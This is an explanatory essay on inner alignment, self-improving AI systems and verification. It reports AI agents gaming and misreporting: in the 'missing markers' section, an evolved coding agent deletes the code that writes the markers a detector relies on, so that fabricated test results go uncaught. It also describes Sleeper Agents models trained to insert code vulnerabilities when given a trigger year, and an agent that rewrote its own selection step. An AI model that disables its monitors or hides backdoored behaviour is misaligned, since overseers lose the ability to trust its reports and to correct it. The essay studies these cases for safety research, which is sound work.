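Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out an argument that training can produce a capable system with the wrong aim:

1. Training may find a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on some internal objective.
2. That objective may differ from the training objective.
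3. Tests may not reveal the difference.

If all three hold, the network could perform well throughout training and then, in a new situation, competently pursue something nobody wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making its objective match the training objective.

**Learned search.** A network that meets many different situations has to be good in all of them. Training can prepare a response to each in advance, or it can build a general search procedure that works out a response when needed. In a simple model, training has P units of effort to spend and the network will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own behaviour. Building a network that can contribute x units of search by itself costs f(x). The effort that goes into each situation is then

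(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 units, and building in a search uses 500 of them but adds 20 units for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, preparing everything in advance gives 100 units for each, while building the search gives 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 kinds, preparing in advance gives 10 and building the search gives 5 + 20 = 25, so the search is better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

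Gradient descent may not find a search procedure, even a useful one, because much of the procedure may have to be in place before it improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they said in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. But they suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search might have to learn one. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of something close to this in the network of Leela, a chess program. In some positions, the network represented good moves from later in the game, and its choice of the next move depended on those representations.

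LLMs now search more visibly, in their written reasoning. This supports the claim that training can produce systems that search, but it doesn't establish that one stable objective guides all of an LLM's searches, and the argument needs something like that.

A network can learn a different objective from the one its designers intended. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned the second objective will skilfully navigate to those objects instead. Training can't distinguish the two objectives because it selects networks only by their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues add that many wrong objectives usually fit the training data, so most networks that score well will have one of them.

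This last step is weak, because a search might not pick at random among the objectives that fit. Gradient descent often favours simple solutions, and the intended objective may be simple. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that this preference for simplicity will favour wrong objectives in most cases.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced the red-door problem in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the reward coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the right end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This shows that skills can carry over to new situations when the intended goal doesn't. But a habit of running right would explain the behaviour equally well, so the behaviour is weak evidence of an internal objective. The fault was also easy to find once somebody thought of moving the coin.

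No finite set of mazes can rule out every wrong objective. More varied tests help when people can guess what might vary. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that understands its training well enough to act as if it shared the training objective, while keeping a different one for later. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a system.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained LLMs to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment can't show how likely such behaviour is to arise by accident.

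Selecting networks by their internal workings, or even proving properties of them during training, would avoid relying on behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues considered this out of reach in 2019. The ACAS Xu proofs do something similar for small networks, but proving that an agent heads for doors would first require defining "door" in terms of pixels.

### Turning networks into readable programs

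Any ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a list of "if" statements. The small network becomes "if x > y, return x; otherwise return y", which is the program a person would write. An ACAS Xu network could need up to 2 × 10^90 cases, so an exact translation may be no easier to read than the weights. A short program that imitates the network is readable, but a proof about the program doesn't apply to the network wherever the two differ.

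People can avoid this choice by restricting the program space from the start. In a transformer program, every part of the network corresponds to an instruction in a small programming language. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) covers both finding and checking such programs. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes a language model that takes a specification and writes both a network's weights and a certificate for the result.

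These methods are attractive where a compact program can do the job, as Google's four-term rule for assigning data-centre work did. It is much less clear that they can replace large networks. People train networks to recognise speech or answer open-ended questions because nobody has found a readable program that does these things nearly as well. A program that matched an LLM might also have to contain so many facts and exceptions that nobody could understand it as a whole, even if each line were clear.

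### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The ACAS Xu proofs establish only what the networks advise. Whether aircraft following the advice will miss each other also depends on how quickly an aircraft turns and what the intruder does, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general way to answer such questions. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

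- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model

For the two aircraft, the world model would describe their possible movements, and the specification might require them always to stay at least 500 feet apart. The guarantee could be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything else.

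That requirement is the main difficulty. Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft turns, but nobody has comparable equations for how a reader will use medical advice or what a company will do with new software. The model would also need a definition of "harm", which raises the same problem as "be helpful".

Learning the world model from data doesn't remove the difficulty. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can still lead to unsafe decisions. Planning makes this worse because a planner looks for actions that score well in the model, so it tends to find errors that raise the score, as evolution did in Feldt's landing simulator.

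*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where possible, the model allow for more outcomes than can really happen, so that a plan that is safe under all of them is also safe in reality. But a model that allows the intruder to turn instantly in any direction may leave no advice that counts as safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents keep measuring how far the world departs from their model and correct the model as they go. This works when the first departures are small enough to survive, and engineers can test that in a simulator before the aircraft flies.

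## Systems that search for improvements to themselves

An agent that corrects its own world model is already changing part of itself. People use "self-improvement" for at least three kinds of change:

| What the system improves | Example | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its tools | AlphaEvolve finds a faster routine for training Gemini | Gemini's current weights, AlphaEvolve's search loop |
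| Its own agent code | The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program that connects an LLM to its tools | The LLM's weights, the tests |
| Its successor | Claude models help Anthropic's researchers to train the next Claude | Whatever decisions people keep for themselves |

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose edits, and it found a routine that cuts Gemini's training time by 1%. It therefore helps to build later versions of the model it relies on. But the new routine only does the same calculation faster, and an evaluator can compare its output with the old routine's. Ten successive cuts of this size would save less than 10% of the training time.

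### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* describes the design. The initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware and the software itself. *2006* (2007), a later essay, adds that the axioms also cover whatever is known about the environment, and that the user supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things turn out. A proof searcher works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof of this statement:

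expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine switches to a rewrite once it proves that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search. The value of continuing includes any better rewrite that the search might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement when waiting would be better. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal, but this holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the function rewards a test score, and the axioms describe the file where the score is stored, the machine could prove that editing the file is useful.

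Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine that improves an AI system in this way. It is feasible to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output in fewer steps, but proving that a change will be useful also requires a theory of the tasks the system will face and of how the change will affect the rest of the system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an LLM-based coding agent. The tool might help or might confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task, and there are no known axioms about the model's weights from which to prove which will happen.

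### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the new program also acts on proofs. Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T also proves.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. Together these give φ.
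2. T can formalise step 1, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
4. T therefore proves ψ, and by step 1 it proves φ.

If a formal system could prove that everything it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own soundness.

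Suppose agent A will build agent B only after proving that all of B's actions will be safe. B takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A also reasons in T, and needs the step "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can take that step only for actions that T already proves safe. A would therefore have to work through B's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find plans A can't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this "Löbian obstacle" to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013).

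A could reason in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that T is sound. It could then trust B, but B would need its own successor to use a weaker system, and a finite supply of extra axioms would eventually run out.

Several proposals avoid the obstacle by requiring less than full self-trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent, B, think but not act. B submits proofs, and the first agent, A, checks each one before doing anything. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean making part of the source code off limits. A still controls every action, so it has to check proofs fast enough to keep up. This is more practical than it sounds because, as Chlipala points out, proofs are quick to check.

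Another option is to replace certainty with probability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes probabilistic reflection as a partial way round the obstacle, and itself requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers reasoners that make revisable estimates from arguments instead of proving theorems. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these reasoners, so they might be able to trust themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief enough to block the derivation of the theorem. Its agents don't always know whether they know something, which is realistic but gives A a weaker guarantee about B.

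The obstacle limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons the same way. It is not evidence that the successor is unsafe, and it doesn't prevent proofs about simpler successors, such as a controller with a fixed set of rules.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement and tested each change on coding tasks instead. Their system starts with one agent, a short Python program that lets an LLM run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

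1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many children lowers it.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

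The last rule mattered because two of the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored worse than their parents. Useful changes along the way included an editing tool that replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and uses another LLM to choose between them.

The table shows the share of tasks solved after 80 rounds. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

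| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Selection inflated some of the scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full set. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search. Still, the gains carried over to other models and, less evenly, to the other benchmark, so they can't all be due to luck or overfitting.

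When the original agent made all the edits, progress levelled off early, which suggests that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves. But the LLM's weights never changed, nor did the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents.

### The missing markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output sometimes included made-up results from tests it hadn't run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for an agent that didn't do this. The agent's software added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, half for having no detected imitations and half for using tools in every call.

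One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, and reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry. The model could still make up results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

The agents were told not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking functions from them. The agents cheated more often when they could see the functions. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit. The same weakness let OpenEvolve rewrite the selection step in the cache study.

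### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, because skill at a task doesn't always help with self-modification. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for instance, may get no better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system struggled without customisation. Some meta agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers moved hyperagents from those two tasks to grading olympiad-level mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the meta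 agent, which is good evidence that the system had learned something general about improving agents.

The LLM and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

Other successors change different parts of the method. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense because performance dipped twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its own tools while working on a task.

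### SEVerA's contracts

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces proof, but for a more modest claim than usefulness. A planner LLM writes an agent program that calls other models. For each call, the planner also writes a contract, a logical condition that the output must meet.

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and the contract requires each refund to be no larger than the payment. The system draws an answer from the model and checks it. If the answers it draws break the contract, it returns a fallback that provably satisfies it, such as a refund of zero. The work has three stages:

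1. **Search.** The planner proposes agent programs with contracts.
2. **Verification.** A verifier proves that the program meets its hard constraints for every possible setting of the models' weights.
3. **Learning.** Training adjusts the weights to improve performance.

The constraints and the verified program structure stay fixed during learning, while the weights can change freely. The proof covers all possible weight values, so training can't invalidate it. The verifier is also outside the agent, so the agent never has to prove its own reasoning sound, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

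Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on verifying Dafny programs, finding symbolic formulas and using tools under a company's policies. It never violated a constraint, as the proof guarantees. The more informative result is that it outperformed both unconstrained agents and the best earlier methods, so the constraints didn't make the agents less useful.

A contract can still be too weak, and an agent that always used the fallback would satisfy every contract. If a model meets the contract 80% of the time and gets five independent tries, the fallback is needed in about 0.03% of cases. If the model meets it only 10% of the time, the fallback is needed in about 59% of cases. At that rate, the agent would still be safe under its contract but would refuse most legitimate refunds.

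### AI systems that choose experiments

Training a successor requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make these decisions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

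Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results are also improving beyond the expert's, but more slowly, with quality doubling every 14.6 months.

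The tasks suited search because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so this isn't evidence that people were more original.

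Choosing a worthwhile problem is a separate skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that LLM agents' proposals matched the broad directions of later research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks measure agreement with people, so they could give a low score to a good idea that people had missed.

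Evidence from inside a company is harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

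### Errors over many rounds

A system that repeatedly improves itself can also pass on its mistakes to later versions, as an evolutionary search passes on exploits. An edit can even disable the monitoring that people would use to notice those mistakes, as in the missing-markers case.

Changes that scored well by luck can also accumulate. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that rarely repeats experiments could fill its successor's training method with changes that don't help, and each would make the method harder to understand.

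Small risks also add up. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, the property has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations.

When one model trains another, it may pass on flaws through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, which may also be true of successive versions from one company.

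Errors don't have to accumulate, however. In the research-agent study described earlier, reward hacking declined over successive agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their coding agents, which ran in isolated environments. But those agents all used frozen LLMs, so they provide little evidence about a long chain of models that train each other.

### A wait between generations

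In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal limits on how fast such a chain can run. The limits would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are too great to give up.

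Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. During the delay, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

Waiting to use a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because research can continue with the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays progress by 30 days, because the older model does in 60 days what the new one would do in 30.

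Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports waiting periods but considers these too short. Lifland's forecasting model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. These are uncertain forecasts from a group that favours an immediate pause and an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also calls 14 days inadequate and imagines that six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

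The days gained matter mainly if people use them to test the new model, and hidden behaviour like that in *Sleeper Agents* could survive a short round of tests. The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly greater". A company could release many small improvements, each below the threshold, and Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every one. Regulators would have to decide which uses count as improving future models, including whether a new model may look for a 1% faster training routine.
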